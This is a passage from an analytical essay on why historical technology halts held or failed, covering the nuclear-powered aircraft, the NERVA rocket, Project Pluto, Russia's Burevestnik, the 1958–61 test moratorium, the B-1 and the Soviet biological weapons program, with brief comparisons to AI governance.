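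Published figures for the program's cost differ widely, mainly because they use dollars of different years. The GAO put spending through June 1961 at $1,040 million, unadjusted for inflation. The Air Force and the AEC each paid about half, and the Navy added a small amount. Garthoff gives about $7 billion by 1961 without stating the dollar year. That figure is almost certainly in 1996 dollars, because it comes from *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study of the cost of American nuclear weapons, and Garthoff gives other sums from the book in 1996 dollars. Smithsonian magazine gives nearly $1 billion at the time, or $12 billion in 2025 dollars.

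### When the Soviet program ended

In Garthoff's account, the Soviet leadership cancelled its program after the Swallow's flights in mid-1961, for much the same reasons as the Americans. Aviation histories give later dates. Enviweb, a Czech website, describes another design, Aircraft 119, in which a reactor would have heated two of the four engines. Its designers hoped to begin runway trials in late 1965, but it was never built, and the government cancelled it in August 1966 because of tight budgets and newer conventional aircraft. MiGFlug dates the overall research from 1955 to 1969.

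The accounts may describe different stages of the project. Garthoff uses "Aircraft 119" as another name for the Swallow, whereas Enviweb treats it as the Swallow's successor. The flights probably ended in 1961, but design work may have continued on a smaller scale for some years. Neither website documents its account as well as Garthoff does, so the evidence for the later dates is thin. However, the cancellation was not announced, so it would be easy to date it too early.

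Soviet military leaders seem to have lost faith in the aircraft by the end of 1961. That November the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and General Pyotr Ivashutin, a senior intelligence officer, proposed spreading a "legend" that the Soviet Union had successfully tested a nuclear aircraft engine and designed a strategic bomber of unlimited range, based on the Bounder. Garthoff argues that a government would be unlikely to try such a trick unless it had given up on building the aircraft, since the trick might otherwise provoke its enemy into a useful breakthrough. The plan would have exploited the same fear that *Aviation Week* had stirred up three years earlier, but there is no sign that anyone carried it out.

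### How missiles let both sides stop

Kennedy ended the American program without knowing what the Soviet Union would do. The Swallow had not yet flown, and in their most recent estimate, American analysts still thought a Soviet test aircraft was possible within a few years. They lost interest only gradually. In July 1963 they wrote that the Soviet program "may have been cut back or even canceled", but three months later Air Force intelligence was still warning of a possible nuclear-powered bomber in about 1968.

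Each side was ignorant of the other's technical progress, but Soviet leaders were better informed about their rival's decision to stop, because Kennedy had announced it publicly. They still flew the Swallow that summer, and it is not clear how much the American cancellation influenced their own.

Washington could accept this uncertainty because long-range ballistic missiles had made the bomber much less valuable. A missile flies one way, so it needs no refueling, and it has no crew to shield. Garthoff writes that the success of the American missile program impressed the Kennedy administration when it reviewed the aircraft. In the Soviet Union, Nikita Khrushchev created a separate missile force in December 1959 and reduced the role of bombers. A nuclear bomber would have given either country an expensive way of doing what both could already do with missiles, so neither needed a treaty or inspectors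 to keep the other from building one.

The nuclear-powered bomber was vulnerable because it was far from finished and missiles had taken over its main job. Technical failure alone doesn't explain the halt, since the aircraft had not worked in 1953 or 1958 either. Its supporters had kept it going by pointing to a mission that no other weapon could yet perform, and missiles took away much of that argument. Missiles would probably not have been enough to end the project if the aircraft had been cheap and nearly ready, since both countries kept ordinary bombers alongside their missiles.

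The substitute ended the race to build nuclear-powered aircraft, but the wider arms race continued. The United States and the Soviet Union went on building missiles and nuclear submarines, so the halt spared people the risk of aircraft crashing with reactors on board but did not make nuclear war any less destructive.

In the United States the halt has held since 1961, though nobody has tried very hard to reverse it. The Navy later paid Lockheed to develop concepts for converting its C-5A transport to nuclear power, but no such aircraft flew.

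## Cost, lost missions and the nuclear rocket and ramjet programs

When Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered bomber, its engineers were still years from a reactor light enough to fly. Technical failure had much less to do with the end of two related American programs. Engineers on the nuclear rocket ran reactors at full power for up to an hour at a time before the Nixon administration stopped the work in January 1973. Engineers on Project Pluto, a nuclear ramjet for a cruise missile, tested a full-scale engine in the spring of 1964, and the program was cancelled that July. Neither engine was ready to fly, but the main obstacle by then was that too few people needed one enough to pay for the next stage.

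### How a nuclear rocket works

A rocket moves forward by expelling gas from the back. In a chemical rocket, burning fuel both supplies the gas and heats it. In a nuclear thermal rocket, a reactor supplies the heat, so designers can choose whichever gas works best. *Experience Gained from the Space Nuclear Rocket Program (Rover)* (Koenig, 1986) describes the American design, in which a pump sends liquid hydrogen around the nozzle and the outer parts of the reactor to cool them. The hydrogen then flows through narrow channels in the reactor's fuel, leaves at 2,400 to 2,700 kelvin (roughly 2,100 to 2,400 degrees Celsius) and expands through the nozzle.

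This is no hotter than the exhaust of a chemical rocket. The advantage comes from the hydrogen, because light molecules move faster than heavy ones at the same temperature. Exhaust speed is roughly proportional to the square root of the temperature divided by the molecular weight. Hydrogen has a molecular weight of 2, whereas water vapor, the main exhaust of a rocket that burns hydrogen with oxygen, has one of 18. Chemical engines make up some of the difference by running hotter, but a nuclear rocket still has about twice the exhaust speed of the best of them.

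The saving in propellant is larger than that figure suggests. Engineers calculate it with the rocket equation:

takeoff mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Doubling a rocket's exhaust speed reduces its mass ratio (takeoff mass divided by final mass) to the square root of its original value. If a chemical rocket had to weigh 25 times its final mass at takeoff, a nuclear rocket with twice the exhaust speed would have to weigh only five times its final mass. Koenig gives the same fivefold reduction for a rocket leaving Earth's gravity.

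### What the rocket engines achieved

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the program had two parts. In Rover, the laboratory designed and tested the basic reactors. In NERVA (Nuclear Engine for Rocket Vehicle Application), Aerojet and Westinghouse worked on turning those reactors into an engine. The tests took place at Jackass Flats in the Nevada desert.

The reactor cores were mostly graphite, which stays strong at very high temperatures but erodes in hot hydrogen, so the engineers coated the channels with niobium carbide. Vibration was another problem. During a test in November 1962, bright flashes appeared in the exhaust as the reactor ejected pieces of its core. The engineers then pumped gas through reactors that contained no uranium and found that the flow itself was shaking the cores apart. They changed the design, and by 1964 the vibration had stopped.

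Koenig's chronology shows how far the tests got after that. It reports efficiency as specific impulse, in seconds. Multiplying that number by 9.8 gives the exhaust speed in meters per second.

| Date | Reactor or engine | Highest power (megawatts) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1959 | Kiwi-A | 70 | Ran for 5 minutes, with damage to the core |
| August 1964 | Kiwi-B4E | 940 | About 8 minutes near full power; restarted in September |
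| December 1967 | NRX-A6 | 1,100 | About an hour in one run; specific impulse of 730 seconds |
| June 1968 | Phoebus-2A | 4,080 | More than 12 minutes above 4,000 megawatts |
| December 1968 | Pewee | 503 | 40 minutes; specific impulse of 845 seconds |
| March 1969 | XE' (prototype engine) | 1,100 | 28 starts and 115 minutes of running in all |
| June 1972 | Nuclear Furnace | 44 | 109 minutes |

Pewee's result corresponds to an exhaust speed of about 8.3 kilometers per second. The University of Wisconsin puts the thrust of Phoebus-2A at 930 kilonewtons, or about 209,000 pounds. That was nearly four times the 55,000-pound target for Westinghouse's test reactors.

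Koenig concluded that there was no apparent barrier to a successful nuclear rocket. Los Alamos was not a neutral judge of its own reactors, but the test record supports this claim much better than anything the bomber's supporters could offer for theirs. But the engineers had not shown that an engine could meet NERVA's goal of running for ten hours and starting up to 60 times with 99.5 percent reliability, and they had never flown one.

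### How the rocket lost its missions

The nuclear rocket was first proposed as a backup engine for long-range ballistic missiles. Chemical missiles arrived sooner than expected, so in March 1957 the AEC took Livermore in California, one of the program's two laboratories, off the project. Supporters then proposed using the engine in an upper stage for flights to the moon, and later to carry astronauts to Mars. The Mars proposal lasted longest because saving propellant mattered most on a long trip.

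The program's supporters in Congress worried about its future from early on. In June 1961 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rover* quoted Representative Melvin Price of Illinois, who said the administration's constantly changing plans were "in reality steps to provide a decent burial" for the rocket. Price saw close parallels with the nuclear-powered aircraft, which Kennedy had cancelled less than three months earlier. The rocket program lasted another eleven years, but in December 1963 the government dropped a planned flight test and confined the work to the ground.

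Its most important defender was Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a close friend of President Johnson. According to *Atomic energy*, a history of the nuclear rocket, Anderson's influence helped persuade Johnson in February 1967 to approve NERVA II, an engine with 200,000 to 250,000 pounds of thrust. Congress objected, and opponents argued that the engine would commit the country to a crewed Mars mission, which they expected to cost $200 billion, presumably in dollars of the time. Congress settled for NERVA I, an engine with 75,000 pounds of thrust. The more powerful engine had made the program harder to defend, because members who would have tolerated the research did not want to pay for a Mars mission.

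In 1969 the government dropped plans to follow the moon landings with a crewed flight to Mars and ended the Saturn V, the giant rocket that would have lifted NERVA into space. The Nevada National Security Site (2023), which runs the former test area, says this decision eventually ended the nuclear rocket. NASA engineers looked for another use for the engine. *The Last Days of the Nuclear Shuttle (1971)* (2016) describes their plan for a reusable nuclear stage to carry crews and cargo between space stations in Earth orbit and lunar orbit. But analysis showed that chemical rockets would do this more cheaply. Nixon had meanwhile cut NASA's budget severely, and the agency put its hopes in the space shuttle.

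The government had spent about $1.5 billion on the rocket by January 1973, according to Koenig, who does not adjust for inflation. Big Think gives roughly $10 billion in 2025 dollars. That is close to the value of $1.5 billion in 1973 dollars, but the government spent most of the money in the 1960s, when a dollar bought more, so the true equivalent is probably higher.

### Project Pluto

A ramjet is a jet engine that has no compressor and relies on its forward speed to force air in, so it works only when it is already moving fast. In a nuclear ramjet, the air flows straight through the reactor, as in General Electric's engine for the bomber. Pluto's missile would have used this engine to fly at treetop height at about three and a half times the speed of sound, dropping nuclear bombs on targets that might be hours apart. The missile had no crew, so its designers could leave out the heavy shielding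 that had made the bomber unworkable.

Livermore began work in 1957 and named its test reactors Tory. In May 1961 the engineers ran Tory II-A, a smaller version, for a few seconds. In 1964 they ran the full-scale Tory II-C on a railroad car in Nevada. The car stood still, so they blew in compressed air to simulate supersonic flight. Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) reports that the reactor ran for five minutes at 513 megawatts, equivalent to more than 35,000 pounds of thrust.

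The AEC and the Air Force cancelled the project on July 1, 1964. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, puts the total cost at $260 million, apparently unadjusted for inflation. That would be about $2.7 billion in 2025 dollars. The agency says the missile had become hard to justify because the Air Force was already deploying ballistic missiles that could carry out Pluto's missions, and because Pluto would have deafened and irradiated people along its route, including those in allied countries, before it dropped any bombs.

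Flight tests were the next step, and nobody had a safe way to do them. The engine released radioactive material in its exhaust, and a missile that could not run out of fuel might have kept flying if its controls failed. Air Force Magazine (1964) reported just before the cancellation that the Pentagon was studying a test program costing between $200 million and $500 million. Even the lower figure was more than three-quarters of what the project had cost so far. The magazine added that successful tests would make it awkward not to develop the weapon. Members of Congress had a similar worry that NERVA II would create pressure for a Mars mission.

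Some officials also feared the Soviet reaction. According to *SLAM*, a history on the website of the company that would have built the missile, the Defense and State Departments ended the project as "too provocative" because they feared the Soviet Union would build a copy, which the United States could not defend against either. The company has some reason to prefer an explanation in which its weapon was too powerful to build. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (Hecla and Kemp, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, that Congress saw no well-defined military purpose for the missile. Both explanations could be true, since a government has little reason to risk provoking an enemy with a weapon it does not need.

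### What it would have taken to restart

The cancellations left behind people, test sites, fuel designs and documents, and these lost their value at different rates.

The staff of both programs dispersed quickly. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* says the ramjet's cancellation suddenly left hundreds of scientists without work. *The Space Shuttle Decision* reports that employment on NASA's programs fell from 394,000 in 1966 to 144,000 in 1971, so the rocket's engineers had few similar jobs to go to when they lost their program.

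The documents lasted much better. Koenig's history of the rocket, written with Air Force money thirteen years after the cancellation, records what each reactor did, what its fuel contained and how it failed. A new team could use it to avoid the vibration problem, for example, but would still have to make the fuel and build the engine. Someone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, already has most of the finished product.

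Veterans of the program thought restarting it would be fairly easy. Some twenty years after the main tests, Robbins and Finger called NERVA a comprehensive and viable base for new missions. Farbman, who counted himself among the "incurable marketeers", told a NASA workshop in 1990 that NERVA offered a low-risk, short-term route to Mars. His employer, Westinghouse, had built the reactors and stood to win contracts.

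These estimates gave too little weight to changes in what the government would allow. One of NERVA's test reactors contained 182 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 93 percent, which is suitable for nuclear weapons. When the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) returned to nuclear rockets in the 2020s, it chose uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. DARPA (2023) explained that this fuel presented fewer logistical hurdles. But the old program had achieved its best results with highly enriched fuel, so the new team could not assume that the less enriched fuel would last as long or run as hot.

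Testing had also become harder. Rover's engineers mostly let the exhaust blow away across the desert and did not test a system for cleaning it until the Nuclear Furnace in 1972. A modern program would need such a system from the start, at a much larger scale. Stricter testing standards therefore added to the cost of restarting, as did the loss of staff.

### Timberwind and DRACO

American work on nuclear thermal rockets nevertheless resumed twice. In 1987 the Pentagon secretly began Timberwind, initially to develop a fast rocket for missile defense. Two years later President George H. W. Bush proposed sending astronauts to Mars, and NASA returned to the subject. Kingsbury (1992) described both efforts to a House subcommittee in *Space Nuclear Propulsion*. GAO's summary of that testimony, also titled *Space Nuclear Propulsion* (1992), notes that NASA planned to use fuel encased in rods while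 the Pentagon packed its fuel differently, so the two programs were not restarting the same reactor.

The Pentagon's program ended in 1994. By then NASA had again dropped Mars as a priority, and Atomic Insights' *U.S. Nuclear Rocket Programs* described the nuclear rocket as once more "a technology with no mission". It also noted the irony that NASA had favored a nuclear engine partly to protect the crew from radiation, because a faster trip would reduce their exposure to natural space radiation by more than the reactor added.

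The next attempt was DRACO (Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations), which DARPA started in 2020 with $10 million. It was first called Reactor on a Rocket, or ROAR, but agency scientists changed the name because they thought it might attract unwanted attention, according to Breaking Defense (2025). NASA joined in 2023 and said it would commit up to $300 million, including up to $250 million to design and develop the engine. The partners planned to fly DRACO in 2027 and keep the reactor switched off until it reached orbit.

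DARPA withdrew from the DRACO nuclear rocket program in 2025. The Space Review reported that the public learned of the withdrawal at the end of May from a sentence in NASA's budget request. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, later explained that the agency had started DRACO before SpaceX brought down the price of launches. A nuclear rocket saves propellant, but that saving is worth less when launching more propellant is cheap. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that safe ground tests had proved difficult.

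The 1973 cancellation held for only about fourteen years, until the Pentagon began similar work. No law or treaty prevented either revival, and DARPA needed only a small budget and a plausible mission to start again. Yet more than fifty years after Rover ended, no country has flown a nuclear thermal rocket. Each American revival reached the expensive stage and then faced the question of whether a chemical rocket could do the job for less, which had also ended NERVA.

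### NASA's plans in late 2026

The budget request that revealed DRACO's end also eliminated funding for nuclear electric propulsion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Less than a year later, NASA announced Space Reactor-1 Freedom, an uncrewed spacecraft that would use nuclear electric propulsion. It is supposed to leave for Mars by the end of 2028 and arrive in 2029. In October NASA reported contracts for the spacecraft's nuclear power module. On November 24 NASA (2026) said it had completed a major review and settled key elements of the design. In early December the launch date was still 2028, according to KWBU's *NASA wants to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars and beyond* (2026).

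Unlike Rover's nuclear thermal rockets, nuclear electric propulsion uses a reactor to generate electricity, which charges gas atoms and drives them out of a thruster. The thrust is very low, but the engine uses propellant even more efficiently than a nuclear thermal rocket and can run for a long time. The planned reactor would supply at least 20 kilowatts of power, whereas NERVA's produced 1,100 megawatts of heat. The Soviet Union launched dozens of reactors into orbit, often to power spy satellites. If the mission succeeds, its spacecraft will be the first powered by fission to travel beyond Earth orbit, according to The News International's *NASA's nuclear-powered journey to Mars is taking shape with new plans* (2026).

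NASA has avoided most of the cost of restarting work on nuclear thermal rockets by choosing a small electric system. It does not need to build a thousand-megawatt reactor or find somewhere to test one. But the mission is still two years from its planned launch, and the United States has started and ended several nuclear propulsion programs over the past 75 years.

### Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile

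Russia revived the idea behind Pluto. In March 2018 it unveiled the Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and a nuclear warhead, which Russian media say had been in development since 2001. Hecla and Kemp cite reports of more than a dozen failed launches before 2020. In August 2019 an explosion killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists, apparently while a team was recovering a test missile from the sea.

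On October 21, 2025, Russia tested the missile over the Arctic and said that it had flown 14,000 kilometers in 15 hours. Norwegian officials confirmed that the test took place and that the missile flew much longer than before, but they gave no distance. The Russian figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometers per hour, almost exactly what Hecla and Kemp calculated the missile would need to stay in the air, so the claim is at least consistent with their model. If the reactor did power the flight, the missile was the first nuclear-powered aircraft of any kind to fly.

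The Russian missile's design differs from Pluto's. Hecla and Kemp measured the missile in Russian videos by comparing it with objects of known size, including a fire extinguisher and a utility desk. They concluded that it is about 9.5 meters long, flies slower than sound and almost certainly uses a turbojet, which has a compressor, instead of a ramjet. They estimate that its reactor produces about 4.3 megawatts while cruising, less than a hundredth of Tory II-C's output. Air probably passes straight through the reactor, so the missile would leave a radioactive trail, as Pluto would have.

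Ballistic missiles had made Pluto's nuclear cruise missile unnecessary by 1964, and Russia has plenty of them. But Russian publications describe the Burevestnik as a response to improving American missile defenses, which might one day stop some of those ballistic missiles. Few outside experts find this rationale convincing. Hecla told Michigan Public that defenders already shoot down cruise missiles routinely and that this one should not be much harder to hit. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies missiles at Middlebury College, called it "kind of useless". Hecla suspects that someone in the nuclear industry won over President Putin, or that the missile is a step toward more useful nuclear-powered drones or spacecraft.

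The halt has held in the United States since 1964. It may have removed one reason for the Soviet Union to build such a missile in the 1960s, but it could not stop a later Russian government from deciding that the weapon was worth having. A halt based on lack of need gives little protection against a rival that sees a need, even mistakenly. Other countries may be interested too. Hecla and Kemp found that most of the current literature on uncrewed nuclear-powered aircraft comes from China, although all of the papers published since 2018 describe computer models, with no public sign of experiments.

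## Halts that were broken, evaded or reversed

Most of the halts described so far held, at least within the country or profession that ordered them. Understanding why they held also requires examining halts that failed. For example, if a head of government had backed every halt that held, that backing alone would not explain their success if the failed halts had it too.

Three Cold War halts failed in different ways. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and President Reagan revived it in 1981. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 while secretly expanding its program to make them.

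### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs, and many people worried about the fallout. On August 22 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations on a permanent ban began, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened in Geneva on October 31. Each government stopped testing on its own authority, without signing a treaty or admitting inspectors.

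The halt to nuclear testing nearly failed in its first week. On November 7, Eisenhower (1958) reported in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union had kept testing after the talks began. The United States was no longer bound by its August offer to suspend testing, but it kept its own tests suspended, and the Soviet tests soon stopped.

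The talks moved slowly, and in 1959 the United States and Britain extended the pause by two months, to December 31. According to Time, the Soviet Union then said it would not test again until another country did, so the United States would take the blame if it went first. Some Americans thought resuming tests was worth that risk. Time's *Nuclear Test Debate* reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, wanted to resume testing, perhaps underground, so the country would not fall behind.

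On December 29, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the moratorium would expire in two days and that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing". He promised to give notice before resuming tests and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. The next day, the Atomic Energy Commission (1959) drafted a statement that mentions inquiries about how ready the country was to test again.

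From January 1960, the American halt to nuclear testing had no agreed duration. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara that February and tested three more by April 1961. Taken literally, the Soviet promise not to test expired with the first French explosion, but the Soviet Union waited another eighteen months and resumed testing during the Berlin crisis, so the French tests probably served mainly as an excuse.

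The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the most powerful man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. Engineers could not have prepared such a series in a few days, so they must have done much of the work during the moratorium. That work broke no promise, because the moratorium covered only explosions. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

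The pause had lasted nearly three years. Any of the three governments could end it alone, and all of them still had their weapons laboratories, staff and designs. The American pledge held for the fourteen months it covered. The open-ended pause that followed depended on each side preferring not to be the first to end it, and it ended when Soviet leaders changed their minds.

### The cancellation and revival of the B-1

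The Air Force wanted the B-1 to replace the B-52, a bomber from the 1950s, and to fly low enough to avoid Soviet radar. When President Ford left office in January 1977, his long-range budget included 244 of them. President Carter, who had campaigned against the aircraft, cancelled production on June 30. The estimated price had risen from $30 million to $100 million each, according to the Federation of American Scientists. B-52s could also serve as a substitute by launching the new cruise missiles without entering heavily defended airspace.

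Congress narrowly agreed. The House voted 202 to 199 to take back the production money, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine. Congress also provided more than $400 million for further research and development.

Carter had deliberately left room to reconsider. Time's *Carter's Big Decision* noted in 1977 that continued research would let him return to the B-1 if technical or political developments made it more attractive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006) describes the test flights that followed as "insurance".

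Much of the bomber program survived as a result. Rockwell, the manufacturer, had built three aircraft and almost finished a fourth. Bodilly (1993) writes in *Case Study of Risk Management in the USAF B-1B Bomber Program* that Congress paid to complete the fourth and keep all four flying. They logged more than 2,000 hours of tests, which showed that the structure and engines were sound. Barefield (1997) reports in *The Heavy Bomber Industrial Base* that Rockwell also spent its own money on development and studies. The company lent engineers and technicians to other aerospace firms, so it had a better chance of getting them back than the nuclear rocket program had after its staff dispersed.

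Any later president with enough votes in Congress could undo the cancellation. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran soon made more politicians eager to look strong on defense. In 1980 Congress required the Pentagon to have a new bomber in service by 1987, a deadline that favored an existing design. The main alternative, a stealth bomber that radar would have trouble detecting, would take longer to develop.

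Reagan had criticized the B-1's cancellation during the 1980 campaign. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, doubted that the bomber would be useful for long enough to justify its price, but Reagan decided in July 1981 to buy 100 of an improved version, the B-1B. He announced the decision in October, a little over four years after the cancellation, along with plans for 132 stealth bombers.

Reviving the B-1 was expensive, though cheaper than designing a similar bomber from scratch. In January 1982 the Air Force committed the first $2.2 billion of an authorized $20.5 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US lays out $2.2 billion to get B-1 bomber going*. Bodilly cites outside estimates of $30 billion to $40 billion for the whole program. The Air Force saved time by returning to the original contractors without a competition. The first B-1B flew in October 1984, less than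 three years after the contract, and the bomber entered service two years later.

Engineers had not fully developed the B-1A's electronics when Carter stopped production, and this caused trouble for the B-1B, whose defensive electronics performed poorly in service. Congress had also fixed the budget and the delivery date, so when technical problems arose, the Air Force could meet both only by accepting a less capable aircraft.

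### How surviving capacity affects a halt

In *Reconstituting a Production Capability*, a study of reopening closed production lines for RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, Birkler (1993) found that restarting took about 10 percent of the original program's one-time labor, such as design work and toolmaking. The figure comes from only two aircraft, and one of those restarts had only been proposed. It also doesn't apply directly to the B-1, which had never reached full production. For a broader group of aircraft and one missile, the first delivery came one or two years sooner after a restart than in the original program.

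Contractors told the researchers that they would need to keep certain tools, technical data and know-how to restart production. Birkler recommended filming assembly work and interviewing key staff before they left, and noted that storing tools could cost less than disposing of them under government rules. Some manufacturers, however, had an incentive to prevent an old line from ever reopening and competing with their next product. Anyone who wants a halt to last could scrap the tools and records, which would make restarting more expensive.

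A halt can hold even while the means to resume survive, as the halts to the supersonic airliner and to recombinant DNA experiments did. Those means matter most once someone with authority wants to resume, because they make resuming less expensive and give opponents less time to respond. They can also influence the decision itself, as in 1981, when the B-1 was one of the few bombers that could meet the 1987 deadline.

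Barefield warned that other restarts might not go as smoothly as the B-1's. By 1997, aerospace companies were less willing to invest on the possibility of a contract, and many skilled workers who lost their jobs left the industry for good. A halt in a shrinking industry may therefore become hard to reverse even if nobody destroys anything.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The United States announced the end of its biological weapons program in November 1969. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted the facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, required every member to give up such weapons. The Soviet Union therefore had to end a program it had begun in 1928.

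At the end of 1971, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons program, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet leaders had thus decided to evade the halt before they agreed to it, and the program grew. Its scientists used the new techniques of molecular genetics to try to make microbes more dangerous and harder to treat. The Asilomar organizers had left this military side of genetic engineering off their agenda.

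Much of the work went on behind a civilian front. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, officially a maker of medicines and vaccines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, the organization had some forty sites, and about half of its staff worked on cures and antidotes. The cover was effective partly because Biopreparat did so much real medical work. The ministries of defense, agriculture and health ran other parts of the program. Leitenberg also describes at least seven or eight standby plants, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

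Britain's draft of the treaty had included on-site inspection and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. US officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspection (Cross, 2021). The American negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement". Western governments could not demand to inspect a suspicious laboratory, and equipment for growing microbes looks much the same whether the product is a vaccine or a weapon. They got a detailed account of the Soviet weapons program only in October 1989, when the director of one of its major laboratories defected to Britain.

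Inspection might not have uncovered everything, because inspectors would have had to judge the purpose of work that was often legitimate, much as inspectors of an AI agreement would have to tell permitted computing from forbidden training. But access did help in the 1990s, when staff of American and European aid programs worked on converting the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites and could confirm that these had moved to civilian work. Russia did not open its three main military laboratories, so in 2014 Leitenberg could not say whether the weapons program had ever fully ended. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that Russia denies having such a program and that Western officials have doubts.

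The Soviet motive for violating the treaty is harder to establish. Much of the evidence comes from former Biopreparat employees, and even their managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions, according to the National Defense University, a US military college. American deception may have influenced the decision. After 1969 a double agent working for the United States told Soviet intelligence that the American program was secretly continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this had not affected the decision. If so, the Soviet Union expanded its program after its main rival had really stopped, and a rival's halt does not always make a government feel safe enough to stop too.

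### What the broken halts achieved

Defenders of such halts can reply that even a temporary or partial one may gain time or lead to a better agreement. Their best evidence is the test moratorium, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went nearly three years without a nuclear explosion. The Soviet tests of 1961, however, quickly made up for some of the lost time.

The moratorium may also have helped produce the treaty of August 1963, in which the three governments agreed not to test in the atmosphere, in space or underwater. In February 1960, during the pause, Eisenhower (1960), in *The President's News Conference*, proposed ending tests wherever the ban could be effectively controlled. The 1963 treaty took a similar approach by leaving out most underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. But it came almost two years after the moratorium collapsed, and the Cuban missile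 crisis had given both sides a new reason to negotiate. The moratorium probably helped diplomats work out what they could agree on, but they might have reached the same agreement without it.

The treaty also achieved less than its early supporters had hoped. Eisenhower had said in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations* that a test suspension was not itself disarmament and would matter if it led to limits on material for weapons. The 1963 treaty set no such limits, and testing continued underground.

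AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that test bans probably helped keep bombs from becoming ever more powerful, since the largest explosion was in 1961. The moratorium explains little of this, because that explosion was part of the test series that ended it. The later treaty is a more plausible cause, although more accurate missiles also reduced the need for enormous bombs.

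Delaying the B-1 had some value even for people who wanted a bomber. The B-1B's radar cross-section, a measure of how visible an aircraft is to radar, was a tenth of the B-1A's, and the Air Force bought 100 instead of the 244 in Ford's plan. Work on cruise missiles and stealth also advanced in the meantime. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, later said that the B-1 decision had been close in 1977 but "wasn't close at all" by 1981, because the alternatives had improved. By Brown's reasoning, the progress made during the pause was a good reason to make the cancellation permanent, but Reagan bought the aircraft anyway.

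The biological weapons treaty did not delay the Soviet program, but it gave other governments a legal basis for objecting once they knew about it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program and repeatedly denied it existed. Russia publicly admitted to it in 1992, under American pressure and after the Soviet Union collapsed.

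## How far authority, cost and rivalry explain which halts held

No single explanation fits every halt. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after its main rival had stopped, and Congress refused to revive an American airliner while two foreign competitors were flying. Simple theories of rivalry would predict neither outcome, and explanations based on authority or cost have similar exceptions.

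The table compares ten halts. The unspent share usually covers only the cost of reaching the next milestone with a published estimate, so finishing the project would have cost more. For the airliner, the share is calculated from the $860 million that *Supersonic flight*, a March 1971 newspaper article, reports as already spent and the $500 million or more that Gizmodo says Boeing still needed to fly two prototypes.

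| Halt | Who ordered it | Who could restart the work | Share of cost unspent | Substitute | Active rival | Tested? | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | US, Soviet and British governments | Any of the three | Not applicable | Laboratory research, in part | Each other; France | Yes | Nearly 3 years | Soviet Union resumed |
| US nuclear aircraft, 1961 | President Kennedy | President and Congress | About half, to a first flight | Ballistic missiles | Soviet Union | Barely | 65 years so far | Still in force |
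| Soviet nuclear aircraft, 1961 or later | Soviet leaders | Soviet leaders | Unknown | Ballistic missiles | None after the US stopped | Unknown | About 60 years so far | Still in force |
| US nuclear ramjet, 1964 | AEC and Air Force | President and Congress | 43 to 66 percent, to flight tests | Ballistic missiles | Russia, decades later | No | 62 years so far | Still in force |
| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress | President and Congress, or private investors | At least 37 percent, to fly prototypes | Slower jets | Britain and France; Soviet Union | Yes | 55 years so far | Still in force |
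| Soviet biological weapons, 1972 | Treaty members | Soviet leaders, in secret | Not applicable | Unclear | None after the US stopped | Yes | Never | Soviet leaders evaded it |
| US nuclear rocket, 1973 | Nixon administration | President and Congress | No estimate | Chemical rockets | Soviet researchers | Yes | 14 years | Pentagon began similar work |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Leading biologists | Any equipped laboratory | Little | None | Many laboratories | Unclear | 7 months, its full term | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
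| B-1A bomber, 1977 | President Carter | President and Congress | Most; 4 of 244 aircraft built or nearly built | Cruise missiles on B-52s | None that decided the matter | Yes | 4 years | President Reagan bought the B-1B |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | White House | Funding agencies; laboratories with other money | Not published | Safer methods, for some questions | Laboratories without US money | Yes | 38 months, for 11 projects | Government adopted a review policy |

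### Control over something the work needs

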